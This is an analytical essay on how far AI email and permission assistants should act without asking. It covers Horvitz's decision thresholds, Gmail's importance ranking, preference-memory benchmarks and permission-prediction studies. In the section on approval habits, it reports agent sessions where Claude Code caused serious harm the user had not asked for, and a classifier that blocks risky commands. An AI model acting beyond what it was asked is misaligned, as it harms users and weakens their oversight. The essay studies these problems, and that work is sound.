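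People still disagreed about who was responsible for what an agent did. Maes thought that users should be responsible for their agents, as they are for any other software. That is reasonable if the user has set the agent's thresholds and can read its report, but harder to accept if the company that provides the assistant decides when it asks the user.

An audience member asked how this would apply to medical systems and cockpits. Maes replied that she worked on tasks where an error does little harm, such as suggesting a web page the user doesn't care for, because she thought it would be very hard to build agents that are always right. Her case for delegation therefore applies to an assistant that labels mail, but it can't simply be extended to one that sends replies or deletes files, where errors can do more harm. For those actions, Shneiderman's insistence on predictability seems the better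 starting point, although on-screen sliders don't help when mail arrives overnight and the user isn't there to operate them.

### Lookout

Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research thought the two sides should be combined. His 1999 paper *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* described Lookout, an assistant for Microsoft's mail and calendar program Outlook. When a user opened a message, Lookout estimated the probability that she would want to look at her calendar or schedule an appointment. It used a text classifier that Horvitz's team had trained on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to scheduling. Lookout kept learning from whether the user turned to her calendar soon after reading a message.

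Depending on the probability, Lookout did nothing, asked whether the user wanted help, or went ahead. When it went ahead, it found a date and time in the text, opened the calendar and filled in a draft appointment, which the user could edit before saving. If the text was too vague for an exact time, Lookout showed the relevant day, week or month instead. This follows one of Horvitz's twelve design principles, which is to do less, but do it correctly, when uncertain.

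Horvitz was also careful about interruptions. In one mode, an animated character asked the question aloud. If the user ignored it, the character waited for a time that depended on how likely she was to want the service, then made an apologetic gesture and disappeared. Horvitz measured how long several users spent on messages before turning to the calendar, and used the results to set how long Lookout waited before offering help, with longer delays for longer messages. The paper does not report a trial of whether people with Lookout scheduled meetings faster or with fewer mistakes than people without it, so it provides stronger support for the reasoning behind the design than for the product itself.

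The reasoning was still being taught in spring 2026, when Mutlu, in slides for a university design course, called it "the foundational framework" for systems that act on their own initiative.

### Deriving the rule

Horvitz starts from four possible outcomes. The user either wants the action or doesn't, and the assistant either takes it or doesn't. He gives each outcome a utility, a number for how good it is for the user. The choice between acting and doing nothing depends on two differences between these numbers:

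- b, the benefit of a right action: how much better off she is if the assistant does something she wants than if it does nothing.
- c, the cost of a wrong action: how much worse off she is if the assistant does something she doesn't want than if it does nothing.

Let p be the probability that she wants the action. Compared with doing nothing, acting gains b with probability p and loses c with probability 1 − p. The average gain is

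pb − (1 − p)c

This is above zero when p is greater than c/(b + c). If the harm from a mistake equals the benefit of a success, the assistant should act whenever it is more than 50% sure. If the harm is nineteen times the benefit, it needs to be more than 95% sure.

The threshold changes with the user's circumstances. Horvitz notes that an unwanted action is more disruptive when the user is concentrating on something else, which raises c and therefore the threshold. If she is in a hurry, failing to act when she wants help does more harm, so b rises and the threshold falls.

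The assistant can also ask. Horvitz allows the value of a question to depend on whether the user wants the action, but a simpler version shows the logic. Suppose that every question costs her k in time and attention, and that she always answers correctly. The assistant then acts only when it should. It gains b with probability p and pays k in every case, for an average of

pb − k

Asking therefore beats doing nothing when p is greater than k/b. Acting beats asking when the expected loss from a mistake, (1 − p)c, is less than k, the burden of the question. This is true when p is greater than 1 − k/c. The benefit b does not affect this comparison because she gets it either way.

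The assistant should ask between the two thresholds. If k is greater than bc/(b + c), this range does not exist, and the assistant should never ask.

### Archiving and deleting

As illustrative values, b is 1, k is 0.2, and c is 19 for archiving and 999 for deleting. If clearing away an unwanted message saves the woman ten seconds, answering a question takes her two. On that scale, c for archiving is a little over three minutes spent searching for a message that has left her inbox, and c for deleting is nearly three hours spent getting the information back some other way.

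For both archiving and deleting, asking is better than doing nothing when p is above 0.2. The assistant should archive without asking when p is above 1 − 0.2/19, or about 0.989, and delete without asking only when p is above 1 − 0.2/999, or about 0.9998.

The table gives the average gain per message from each choice. Leaving the message alone always scores zero.

| Probability that she wants it | Ask first | Archive without asking | Delete without asking |
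|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | −0.10 | −17.0 | −899 |
| 0.97 | 0.77 | 0.40 | −29.0 |
| 0.995 | 0.80 | 0.90 | −4.0 |
| 0.9999 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.90 |

If the assistant estimates a 0.995 probability that the user wants an action, it should archive without asking but ask before deleting. This applies the idea behind Maes's separate "do-it" thresholds and adds a way to calculate them.

The rule also applies to mail filters. If the assistant is considering a filter for the club's next twelve bulletins, one question covers all twelve. The benefit is then 12 and the harm from a mistake 228, while the inconvenience of asking is still 0.2. Asking about a standing rule is therefore more worthwhile than asking about one message, and the assistant should ask unless it is more than 99.9% sure, compared with 98.9% for a single bulletin.

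### What the rule takes for granted

The probabilities have to be calibrated, meaning that the user wants the action in 99% of the cases where the assistant puts the probability at 0.99. Small errors matter a great deal when the probability is close to 1. If the assistant reports 0.9999 for a group of messages and the true figure is 0.99, it will delete them without asking and lose about 9 per message on average, whereas asking would have gained 0.79.

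Checking calibration at this level is slow. A threshold of 0.9998 allows one mistake in 5,000. Being 95% confident that an assistant is that accurate requires observing about 15,000 deletions without an error. At fifty messages a day, that would take 300 days, even if every message were a candidate for deletion. Lookout's initial training set of 1,000 messages was too small to establish such accuracy, but Lookout didn't need it because the worst it could do was open an unwanted calendar window.

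The rule also requires a value for how good or bad each outcome would be. Lookout came with default utilities, and users could enter their own or set the two thresholds directly. Few people could say whether wrongly deleting a message is 999 times as bad as deleting the right one is good. The harm from a mistake also varies between messages, even for the same action. Archiving most club bulletins by mistake does the woman no harm, but her daughter loses a place if the assistant archives the one with the deadline. Messages that depart from a sender's usual pattern are often both the ones the assistant misjudges and the ones that matter most, so an average based on routine mail will understate the harm of getting them wrong.

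These are also losses to the user alone. If an assistant wrongly accepts the plumber's quote and the user cancels the next day, the plumber may have turned down other work, but his loss counts only as far as she cares about it.

The last assumption is that she reads each question and answers it correctly. Research on approval habits gives reason to doubt this, and later formal models of deference relax it. Suppose she approves half of the mistaken requests without noticing. Asking about a deletion at p = 0.99 then loses about 4.2 on average, so the assistant would do better to leave the message alone. Making the question more prominent might help, but a milder action, archiving the message without asking, would help more. It gains 0.8 at the same probability and clears the message from her inbox as well as deletion would.

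## Gmail's Priority Inbox and AI Inbox: learning what matters from behaviour

To apply Horvitz's rule, an assistant has to estimate the probability that the user wants an action, largely from what she does with her mail. Google began doing this across Gmail in 2010 with Priority Inbox, a view that put the mail it predicted to be important above everything else. Google explained in *Email Overload?* (2010) that messages people open and answer are "likely more important than the ones you skip over". This is usually true, but the exceptions matter a great deal.

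### How Priority Inbox ranked mail

Aberdeen, Pacovsky and Slater described the model in *The Learning Behind Gmail Priority Inbox* (2010). To avoid asking users to label anything, they counted a message as important if the user acted on it, such as by opening it, replying or marking it as important by hand, within a window that closed some days after delivery. The model predicted the probability that the user would do so.

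It used many hundreds of features, in four groups:

- Social features measured how much the user and the sender dealt with each other, such as the share of the sender's mail that she read.
- Content features picked out headers and recent words in the subject line that tended to go with her acting on a message, or ignoring it.
- Thread features covered what she had already done in the conversation, such as starting it.
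- Label features recorded the labels that her own filters applied.

The model was a logistic regression, which gives each feature a weight and adds up the results. Priority Inbox had two sets of weights. The global weights, g, came from all users' mail, and the personal weights, w, came from one user's. With fᵢ as the value of feature i, the score s and the probability p were

s = Σ fᵢgᵢ + Σ fᵢwᵢ

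p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ)

A score of zero meant an even chance that the user would act. The system held the global weights fixed while it adjusted the personal ones, so the personal weights reflected only how that user differed from the average user.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the global weights give the swimming club's bulletin a score of −1.5, which corresponds to a probability of 0.18. The personal weights might add 2 for a parent who opens everything from the club, which raises the probability to 0.62. They might subtract 1.5 for the woman who usually archives the bulletin unread, which lowers the probability to 0.05.

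After each message, the system compared its prediction with what the user did and adjusted the weights. A manual correction counted more than an ordinary click.

Finally, the system marked a message as important if its score was above the user's threshold. Aberdeen and colleagues found that people differed greatly in how much mail they wanted marked, and the researchers could not infer this from behaviour. When a user consistently corrected messages in one direction, the system moved her threshold. In Maxims, the user had set her thresholds directly.

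### How well it worked

In a control group of users, about 80% (±5 percentage points) of the predictions were right. The error rate was three to four times higher for messages that counted as important than for the rest. Aberdeen and colleagues thought this less serious than it sounds, because people open a lot of mail that they would admit is interesting rather than important. That is plausible, but clicks can't show how many of the missed messages mattered.

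Manual corrections are better evidence of what users wanted. Of 160,000 messages that users corrected, the system misclassified 45% with global weights alone, 38% with personal weights added, and 31% with personal thresholds added as well. These rates overstate the system's overall error because people mostly correct messages it has got wrong, but the decline shows that learning about individual users helped.

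About 2,000 Google employees who used Priority Inbox spent 6% less time reading mail than colleagues who received similar amounts, and 13% less time on unimportant mail. For somebody who reads mail for an hour a day, 6% is less than four minutes. Takacsi-Nagy (2010), in *A Priority Inbox update*, reported a larger reduction of 15% for typical users compared with Gmail users who didn't use the feature. Those users and non-users may have differed in other ways, so the employee figure is probably safer.

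The employees were also more confident about archiving or deleting mail in bulk, which is a benefit only if the ranking deserves that confidence.

### What Google discloses about AI Inbox

Gmail still marks individual messages as important. Google's *Importance markers in Gmail* lists signals similar to those used in 2010: whom the user emails and how often; which messages she opens, answers, stars, archives or deletes; and keywords in the mail she usually reads.

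AI Inbox is a separate view that shows suggested to-dos and summaries of topics to catch up on. In its January announcement, Google named three signals for identifying a user's "VIPs": people she emails frequently, people in her contacts, and relationships it can infer from message content. Mehta (2026) reported in *More Gmail users can now use Gemini to skim through work emails* that the feature was reaching business accounts by October, though only in the United States and in English. Neither Google's announcement nor its help page gives an error rate or explains how much ignoring a sender's mail affects that sender's place in AI Inbox.

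According to Google's help page *Manage to-dos and topics with AI Inbox*, AI Inbox draws only on the Primary tab, so it skips anything Gmail has sorted into Promotions or Social. It also leaves out messages the user has archived, deleted, muted or snoozed, and it doesn't support attachments. If an outside assistant archives a message by mistake, AI Inbox will presumably drop that message, so users can't rely on it to catch the error.

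### What an unopened message can mean

A woman might leave two emails unopened: an offer from a shoe shop, and a message from her landlord about January's rent that she is afraid to read. A model that counts clicks records the same behaviour for both. If she takes long enough to answer her landlord, her reply may fall outside the period in which Priority Inbox measures reactions to a message. Aberdeen and colleagues acknowledge that users who take longer than this to react generate no training data.

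Other actions are just as ambiguous. She may leave a delivery notice unopened because the subject line had everything she needed, or open a newsletter out of boredom. When she snoozes a message, she usually intends to come back to it, but AI Inbox filters out snoozed messages along with deleted ones.

Suppose a hospital that a user has never dealt with emails to offer her an appointment after a cancellation. The 2010 model would have had to rely mostly on the global weights, which reflect how other people treat mail with similar features. A language model should do better, even without any history with the sender, because it can read that the appointment is tomorrow and that the hospital needs an answer. This is probably AI Inbox's biggest improvement over Priority Inbox.

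But the message has to reach the Primary tab first. According to Google's *6 Gmail AI features to help save you time*, a separate machine-learning system sorts messages into tabs, using signals such as the sender. If that system files the swimming club's bulletin under Promotions, AI Inbox won't show her the Friday deadline. She can correct the system by dragging the bulletin to the right tab, but only if she notices the mistake.

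Preferences also change, sometimes suddenly. If the woman takes over the swimming club from her husband in September, her long record of ignoring its bulletins becomes misleading, and nothing in the mailbox shows why. A model that updates after every message will adjust, but with one bulletin a month that could take until spring. A model that updates faster will also give too much weight to a week when she is ill.

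### How a ranking confirms itself

Where a message appears affects whether people open it, so a ranking partly produces the behaviour it learns from. Suppose the daughter's school sends five messages a week. The woman opens three of them when they are at the top of her inbox, but only one when they are further down. A simple system, much cruder than Google's, estimates the chance that she will open a message from the school. Each week it moves the estimate halfway towards the share she opened, and it keeps the school's messages at the top while the estimate is at least 0.5. Suppose also that she has flu in week 2.

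| Week | Position of school mail | Opened | Estimate at end of week | Estimate if the mail had stayed at the top |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Top | 3 of 5 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 2 (flu) | Top | 1 of 5 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 3 | Lower | 1 of 5 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| 4 | Lower | 1 of 5 | 0.25 | 0.55 |
| 5 | Lower | 1 of 5 | 0.23 | 0.58 |
| 6 | Lower | 1 of 5 | 0.21 | 0.59 |

She wants the school's mail as much in week 6 as she did in week 1. If it had stayed at the top, one normal week would have brought the estimate back to 0.5. But she opens less of it because it is lower down, and the system keeps ranking it low because she opens less. The estimate drifts towards 0.2 and does not recover unless she intervenes.

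The system has improved by its own measure, which is how accurately it predicts whether she will open a message. When it put the school's mail at the top, it predicted that she would open each of the school's messages and was right three times out of five in a normal week. It now predicts that she won't, and is right four times out of five.

Aberdeen and colleagues at Google saw a mild version of this. Accuracy was 2 or 3% higher among active Priority Inbox users than in the control group, which they attributed to presentation bias. They also ignored messages that the user had no chance to see. This works when she hasn't logged in, but it may not cover a message she scrolled past. The effect was small on average, perhaps because Priority Inbox kept the less important mail on the same page. It should be larger for an assistant that archives mail or replaces the inbox with a summary, because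 the user will open almost nothing that she isn't shown.

One remedy is to show a few low-ranked messages at the top and learn only from those. In the example, showing one school message a week this way would add a little clutter, but within a couple of months it would reveal that she still opens more than half of them. She can also correct Gmail by clicking a message's importance marker, but only if she finds the message. Search has a similar bias. According to Google's *Gmail's upgraded search results help you find the emails you want, faster*, results now factor in her most-clicked emails and frequent contacts, which puts an unopened message from a stranger at a disadvantage.

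### Learning from edits to drafts

When a user rewrites a draft, she shows what she would have preferred, which is more informative than a click. *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (Gao, Taymanov and colleagues, 2024) describes CIPHER, a system that learns from these edits. After a substantial edit, a language model writes a short description of a preference that would explain the changes, such as "informal, short, no closing". CIPHER stores the description with a record of the context. For the next draft, it finds the most similar earlier contexts, combines their descriptions and adds the result to the model's instructions.

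In the main experiment, GPT-4 wrote the drafts and simulated the user, over 200 rounds of emails and 200 of summaries. The simulated user had a different hidden preference for each kind of source document. For example, emails to friends had to be informal, and reports to superiors had to be structured and respectful. Compared with an agent that learned nothing, the best versions of CIPHER reduced the amount of editing by 73% for emails and 31% for summaries.

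Gao and colleagues also tried two methods that learned a single preference for all occasions. These reduced editing on emails, but on summaries they required 20% and 35% more editing than no learning. An assistant that writes to everyone the way its user writes to friends can be worse than one that has learned nothing about her.

The stored descriptions were less accurate than a user would think from reading only the drafts. In the version that needed the least editing on emails, the description was closest to the true preference only 36% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. CIPHER also treats a barely edited draft as confirmation of the preference behind it, so if a tired user sends a mediocre reply unchanged, the system will be more likely to write the next one the same way.

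Three people also edited a mix of summaries from CIPHER and from a version given the correct preference. They left 60% of CIPHER's summaries unchanged, compared with 77% of the other version's. The test was small, and the participants applied preferences that the researchers had assigned to them.

### Tests of what assistants remember

An assistant with memory reuses preferences across many tasks, so it has to recall each preference and apply it only where it belongs. The main tests of this ability use invented users, and language models grade much of the output, so the percentage scores are not error rates for real mailboxes.

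AI models once had serious trouble recalling users' preferences. Zhao, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Recognize Your Preferences?*, wrote 3,000 test items in which a user revealed a preference, such as disliking jazz, and later asked a question where the model could easily overlook it, such as what to do in New Orleans. After ten exchanges on other subjects, most models respected the preference less than 10% of the time. Forgetting explained only part of these failures. On restaurant questions, Gemini 1.5 Pro improved from 7% to 91% when the researchers added a sentence reminding it to consider the user's preferences. These models are now old, but *Towards Natural Personalization* (2026) still found that performance fell as conversations grew longer and users expressed their preferences less directly.

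*BenchPreS* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models leave out a user's stored preferences when they don't suit the recipient, using the kind of writing a mail assistant does. Ten models were given the stored memories of ten imaginary users, each with about 150 entries, five of which were preferences such as humour, emojis or a nickname. The models then wrote to formal recipients, including a tax official and a bank loan officer. One loan application greeted the bank with "Hey there, Financial Wizard!" All ten models could recall every preference, yet GPT-5.2 applied 41% of the preferences it should have left out, and Gemini 3 Pro applied 86%.

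Telling the models to use only suitable preferences cut these rates to 22% and 13%, and the models still applied most of the preferences that did belong. Such an instruction is easy to add and worth including. However, the researchers deliberately chose cases in which most people would know the right answer without being told, such as not making jokes to a tax official.

Memory seems to make models more likely to bring up personal details where they don't belong. *OP-Bench* (2026) compared six models with and without several kinds of memory, and all six did this more often with memory. *PersonaMem-v3* (2026) includes tests with stale or sensitive information, and with preferences that the user has explicitly removed.

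*PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026) used subtler cases and newer models. Each of its 1,227 pairs placed the same preference and request in two situations, and the preference suited only one of them. In one pair, a user who drinks only hand-poured coffee asks what to order at a market. She can afford it in one situation, but in the other she has only enough credit for coffee from the urn. When Claude Opus 5 chose from a list of replies, it picked the right one each time. When it wrote its own reply, it told the user with little credit to skip the urn and visit another shop later.

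That result was typical. Across eight models, including GPT-6 Astra, both written answers were right in only 4% to 18% of the scored pairs, and the models used the preference in both situations in 71% to 92%. A stricter instruction raised GPT-6 Astra's success only from 18% to 27%. Lu and colleagues tested preferences about things like food and films, so the evidence for mail is indirect. But a note that the woman "archives club mail unread" is the same kind of preference, and its exceptions depend on circumstances that nobody has written down.

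Li, Chen and colleagues followed four simulated users through 99 sessions representing four months of work and private life (*Why Bother Me Again?*, 2026). The users were based on characters from two television comedies and had preferences on 14 points, including how long replies should be, how often the assistant should contact them unprompted and how much it should do without asking. They revealed these preferences only by reacting to what the assistant did, and each user changed five of them during the sessions. The table gives averages over four models.

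| What the assistant had | Chose the right option | Right both at work and at home, where the two differed | Right both before and after a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 49.6% | 21.8% | 11.2% |
| Search over stored memories (three systems) | 49.9–50.0% | 19.9–22.2% | 10.8–15.0% |
| A file of notes, read in full each time | 59.2% | 14.4% | 25.4% |
| The correct preference, supplied by the researchers | 99.0% | 99.5% | 98.3% |

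The three search systems did little better than random guessing, which would have been right 45.2% of the time. They mostly retrieved what had happened in earlier sessions, not how the user had reacted. In one case, all three had stored a user's objection to an unrequested reminder, but none retrieved it when the assistant next had to decide how often to contact the user.

The file of notes helped the assistant handle changed preferences but made it worse at keeping work and home apart. In about 27% of the cases where work and home preferences differed, it applied a preference from one setting in the other. Even when Li and colleagues supplied the right answer, the models had trouble with five options, including short replies. When they did choose those options correctly, they followed them only 60% of the time.

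### Who notices a missed message

In *Blame My AI Agent*, Siegler (2026), who writes the technology newsletter Spyglass, describes how Meta's Muse, OpenAI's dots and Anthropic's Claude Duet each give him a morning summary of his important mail. At first he didn't trust them and read his inbox as well. After a few months he was comfortable enough to stop checking it, because he found them very good at "knowing what actually matters". He still rejects every reply they draft, since he wants to know what people receive in his name.

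This is one enthusiast's report, and he may well be right about his own mail. But he could compare the summaries with the full inbox only while he was reading both. Now he will learn of a missed message only if something else alerts him, such as a second email from the sender, and many senders don't write again. If a family didn't confirm its place, the swimming club's secretary would probably assume that it wasn't interested. Siegler's three assistants provide a partial check, because he could look at anything that only one of them flags, but all three may overlook the same kinds of message.

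A user could also read a random sample of the messages the assistant left out. If one in 200 of them mattered and she read 50 a month, she would have about a 22% chance of finding at least one mistake in the first month. Her chance of having found one would reach about 95% after a year.

People miss messages too, so an assistant should be compared with how they manage email without one. Siegler used to empty his inbox every day by snoozing almost everything, a habit he calls "untenable", and he suspects he spent more time managing email than answering it. An assistant that flagged most of the messages he needed to answer could easily have been an improvement.

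The evaluations of Gmail and of memory described above don't settle the comparison. The time savings show that people read less, but don't show whether they missed less. Priority Inbox's accuracy figure doesn't show this either, because it treats the user's own behaviour as the right answer. If a user overlooked an urgent message that the model had predicted she would ignore, the prediction counted as correct. A better study would record an assistant's choices without showing them, let people handle their mail as usual, and then ask them to go through everything and mark what they wish they had dealt with. For people with as much mail as Siegler, the assistant's choices might well prove better than their own.

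Even then, the user would recover more easily from overlooking a message herself than from the assistant leaving it out of a summary. A message she skips is still in her inbox, marked as unread, and she may see the sender's name the next time she looks. If she reads only the summary, she loses that second chance. An assistant could partly restore it by ending each summary with the senders and subject lines of everything it left out.

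## Predicting what a user would permit: approval habits and a 2025 experiment

An assistant that is unsure what its user wants can ask her, but designers try to keep such questions rare. One reason is that a user who must approve every step can't start a large task and walk away, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. Another is approval fatigue, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes as people no longer paying close attention to what they approve. An assistant that could predict the user's answer wouldn't need to ask, but it would then be deciding for her.

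### How often people click yes

Claude Code, Anthropic's assistant for programmers, edits files and runs commands on their computers. Until August 2026, it asked for approval of most of these actions by default. Users approve 97% of the requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic had earlier reported 93%.

If 97 requests in 100 are harmless, a careful reader will approve 97 of them, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. Anthropic commissioned a more informative test, in which a research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the text of one approval request changed to a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared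 early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more other requests.

The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had little to lose. Someone protecting her own mailbox would probably do better, at least for the first few requests. But the user in the example in the section on Maxims and Lookout missed half of the mistaken requests, and a real user may miss more.

People seem to read more carefully when they are asked to approve a whole task. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, which suggests that they read them. It doesn't show that they would notice a danger in a plan, because many who reject one may only want the work done differently.

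Many users also turn off some or all approval requests. Anthropic reports that 62% had at some point bypassed them or clicked "don't ask again" for commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with approval requests switched off. More experienced users go without manual approval more often. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval about 20% of the time. By 750 sessions, this had risen to more than 40%.

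Experienced users also interrupt Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn is the work Claude does between a user's message and the point where it stops. Anthropic concludes that experienced users still supervise Claude, but have moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in when necessary. That is plausible, though many interruptions have little to do with preventing harm. About a third supplied missing technical context or corrections, and 17% happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much.

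All of these figures come from the company itself and describe people using one coding product. Programmers can often restore earlier versions of their files, and they may be at the screen while the assistant works. Nobody is watching when an assistant sorts email overnight, and interrupting it cannot undo a reply it has already sent.

Anthropic published the August figures to explain why it was making "auto mode" the default in Claude Code. In this mode, a separate AI model checks actions and blocks those it classifies as too risky. It blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the testers' study. Anthropic also found that 6.3% of manually approved sessions involved serious harm the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of sessions in auto mode. This comparison is weaker evidence because it covers only sessions that the company's safety system had already flagged, and because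 users who choose manual approval may be doing riskier work. In October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps, although its published data covered only Claude Code.

### An imagined assistant in 2049

Auto mode applies largely the same rules to everyone. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) tried to predict what each user would allow. They surveyed 203 adults in the United States through the site Prolific, after excluding two others for invalid responses.

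Participants imagined living in 2049 and training a personal assistant called MIRA to manage permissions for them. *PrivacySim* (Flemings and Annavaram, 2026) reproduces part of the questionnaire. In one scenario, the user asks MIRA to plan a weekend in San Francisco that includes surfing. A weather app needs the dates and location. A local search app needs those too, but also requests the content of the user's emails. In another scenario, the user wants to pay $1,200 in rent, and the banking app requests items including her account number and password.

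For each piece of data, participants chose one of four answers:

- Yes, always share.
- Yes, but ask me next time.
- No, but ask me next time.
- No, never share.

Each participant worked through 20 such scenarios. Five included data the task didn't need, and all carried a warning that MIRA or the apps might collect too much. The researchers asked participants about their privacy concerns beforehand to make them think about privacy as they answered.

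On average, participants chose "always share" for 33.8% of requests and "never share" for 10.7%. For the remaining 55% or so, they wanted MIRA to ask again. The answers depended heavily on the subject and on the app requesting the data, as these examples show.

| App requesting the data | Always share | Yes, but ask next time | No, but ask next time | Never share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film database | 58.3% | 33.7% | 5.9% | 2.1% |
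| Calendar, for work | 43.8% | 47.4% | 5.6% | 3.2% |
| Email, for work | 27.7% | 53.6% | 8.3% | 10.4% |
| Cloud drive, for work | 22.6% | 64.5% | 7.3% | 5.6% |
| Banking | 24.8% | 50.6% | 11.3% | 13.2% |

For email and files, then, most people were willing to share but didn't want to give a standing permission.

People disagreed most about account credentials, employment details and driving licence numbers, and least about music and hobbies. About 70% of pairs of participants who answered the same questions had similar preferences on at least 60% of the data. This is limited evidence that preferences can be predicted, because most answers were yes and two people chosen at random would agree fairly often anyway.

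Individuals were more consistent on some subjects than on others. In entertainment and smart-home scenarios, about 85% of participants either allowed everything or refused everything. Only about half did so for work, health and social life, and between 32% and 44% for shopping, finance and travel. One reason is that a person may be willing to share her savings goal with a finance app but not her bank account number.

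The answers also included mistakes. Participants had said separately which data they thought some of the tasks needed. When they wrongly believed a piece of data was necessary, they agreed to share it 78% of the time. Even when they had correctly identified it as unnecessary, they agreed to share it 38% of the time. They also withheld data that a task did need. The clearest case was a child's name, which they refused to share 65% of the time.

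### How the model predicts an answer

Wu and colleagues combined two methods. One relies on the user's own history. A language model, OpenAI's o3-mini, is given a short description of the user (age range, education, gender, use of AI and views on privacy) and a list of her past decisions, each with the task, the app, the type of data and her answer. It then predicts whether she would allow a new request and gives a confidence score. Because it works from a written description, it can handle a type of data that nobody has asked her about.

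The other method, collaborative filtering, estimates a participant's missing answers from those of people who answered similarly, much as a streaming service recommends films. The system finds these people by building a network that links each participant to the requests she has answered. If those people refuse to give a tax app their social security number, the system predicts that she will refuse too.

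In the combined version, the language model also receives collaborative-filtering predictions, but only the most reliable ones, which cover 35% of requests. Accuracy fell when the researchers included the weaker predictions. Even with this restriction, the language model tended to follow incorrect predictions.

Wu and colleagues tested the model on decisions it hadn't seen, using only answers of "always share" or "never share". They excluded people who gave such answers in fewer than five scenarios. This left 7,563 decisions by 181 people, including 5,244 decisions to share.

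The combined model was right 85.1% of the time, only slightly more often than when it used the user's own history alone (84.4%). Always saying yes would have been right 69% of the time on the same decisions, so the model's advantage over that rule is about 16 percentage points.

Without any past decisions, the model's accuracy was 66.9%, slightly lower than always saying yes would have achieved, though the model would have shared far less against people's wishes. With decisions from one to four earlier tasks, accuracy rose to 77.7%. A new user would therefore get most of the improvement quickly, but the first predictions about her would be based on little more than her age, education and opinions.

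When the model decided only the requests it was confident about, it was right 94.4% of the time. These made up 25.9% of requests, and it left the rest to the user.

### Mistakes in an ordinary week

Suppose the woman's assistant makes 50 requests for data a day, or 350 a week. This isn't many, since the San Francisco weekend alone required at least six. If she allowed the same proportion as in the test data, she would want to allow about 243 of the week's requests and refuse about 107. The table applies the error rates that Wu and colleagues measured to these two figures.

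| What the model knows | Shares against her wishes, per week | Refuses needlessly, per week | Questions left for her, per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| No past decisions | 33 | 83 | 0 |
| Decisions from 1 to 4 tasks | 27 | 51 | 0 |
| Full history (4 to 16 tasks) | 16 | 36 | 0 |
| Full history, confident predictions only | About 5 mistakes of both kinds | (included at left) | 259 |

A needless refusal is mostly a nuisance, because a booking fails or the assistant comes back with a question. A wrongful disclosure can't be taken back, and sixteen a week come to more than 800 a year. If the user lets the model decide only when it is confident, she still has to answer 37 questions a day, enough to cause the fatigue that prediction was supposed to prevent.

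The model's accuracy varied widely between people. It was right 97.6% of the time for the fifth of users it predicted best and 69.7% of the time for the fifth it predicted worst. One participant shared freely in smart-home, travel and health scenarios but usually refused in social, financial and shopping ones. The model was right about this person 49% of the time, no better than chance. Accuracy was also low for some sensitive data, including 59% for payment details, although the model erred there mainly by refusing too often.

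The test also leaves out more than half of what participants said. Someone who answers "yes, but ask me next time" clearly wants to decide again. The model had to choose between sharing and refusing, and the researchers did not test how well it could recognise when a user wanted to be asked. They present their work as a proof of concept and expect a finished system to let users make decisions themselves and correct its mistakes.

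### Stated answers and actual choices

A vignette, or short imagined scenario, lets researchers ask many people the same question without exposing anyone's data. But the answers may not match what people would do with a real assistant.

Refusing had no consequences in the study. In real use, refusing to share a calendar may mean that the trip doesn't get booked, so people who want to finish a task have a reason to agree. The privacy questions beforehand and the repeated warnings probably made participants more careful than usual, but some may have been less careful because no real password was at risk. Participants also gave all their answers in about 18 minutes, which tends to make people look consistent, whereas a real user's circumstances change over months.

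A company that trained on real approvals to avoid these problems would face a different one. If a user approves 97% of requests, a model can reach 97% accuracy by approving everything. It would have learned from approvals she gave out of fatigue as well as those she meant, and no accuracy score based on the same clicks would reveal the difference.

Asking the user about her attitudes doesn't solve the problem either. Flemings and Annavaram tested whether language models could simulate individual privacy choices from background information. They took 200 participants from each of five published studies, including the one by Wu and colleagues, for a total of 1,000 people and 9,400 answers. They gave nine recent models different combinations of each person's demographics, experience with AI and stated views on privacy, and had the models answer the questionnaire as that person.

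The best result, from Gemini 3.1 Pro, was 40.4%. This isn't directly comparable with the 85.1% above, because the models in this test had to choose among four or five answers in most of the studies and saw none of the person's earlier decisions. Adding background information on both experience and attitudes raised average accuracy by only 3.3 percentage points, to 38.6%. Larger models and longer reasoning made almost no difference.

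Stated attitudes alone predicted choices less well than experience with AI did. Flemings and Annavaram attribute this to the "privacy paradox", in which people who say they worry about privacy tend to share their data anyway. Heavy users of AI were the hardest to simulate. The researchers suspect that the models inferred willingness to share from familiarity with AI, when some of these users were more restrictive. An assistant that sets its permissions from a short questionnaire on the first day would probably make similar mistakes.

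### What people want from a privacy assistant

Researchers have studied a related idea, the personalised privacy assistant, for years. This is a program that learns a user's privacy preferences, adjusts settings and makes some privacy decisions for her, such as answering cookie notices. *Acceptability of AI Assistants for Privacy* (Xu, Tamò-Larrieux and Rossi, 2025) reports discussions of these assistants with 11 experts, mostly legal scholars, and 26 potential users in five focus groups. The participants considered an invented assistant called TamagotchIA, which learned from both what users told it and how they behaved.

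They liked the idea of saving the time it takes to read privacy policies, and several thought an assistant might represent their real preferences better than their own habit of accepting everything. But they wanted it to work mainly from preferences they had set themselves. Some supported letting it learn from their behaviour, while others considered that an invasion of privacy in itself.

The users also wanted regular reports of what the assistant had decided and why, and a way to override it. They said it should not make decisions without their approval. That makes it hard to save them time, since approving each decision brings back the interruptions the assistant was meant to remove. Perhaps they would have accepted approving general rules and checking the reports, but this isn't clear from the study.

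Participants who had studied data protection law doubted that consent given by an assistant for its user would be valid under the GDPR. The experts worried that people might come to depend on such assistants so heavily that they could no longer realistically refuse to delegate, and one expert wanted a right to opt out of delegation altogether. All the groups distrusted large technology companies as providers, although some users concluded that private companies were the most realistic option.

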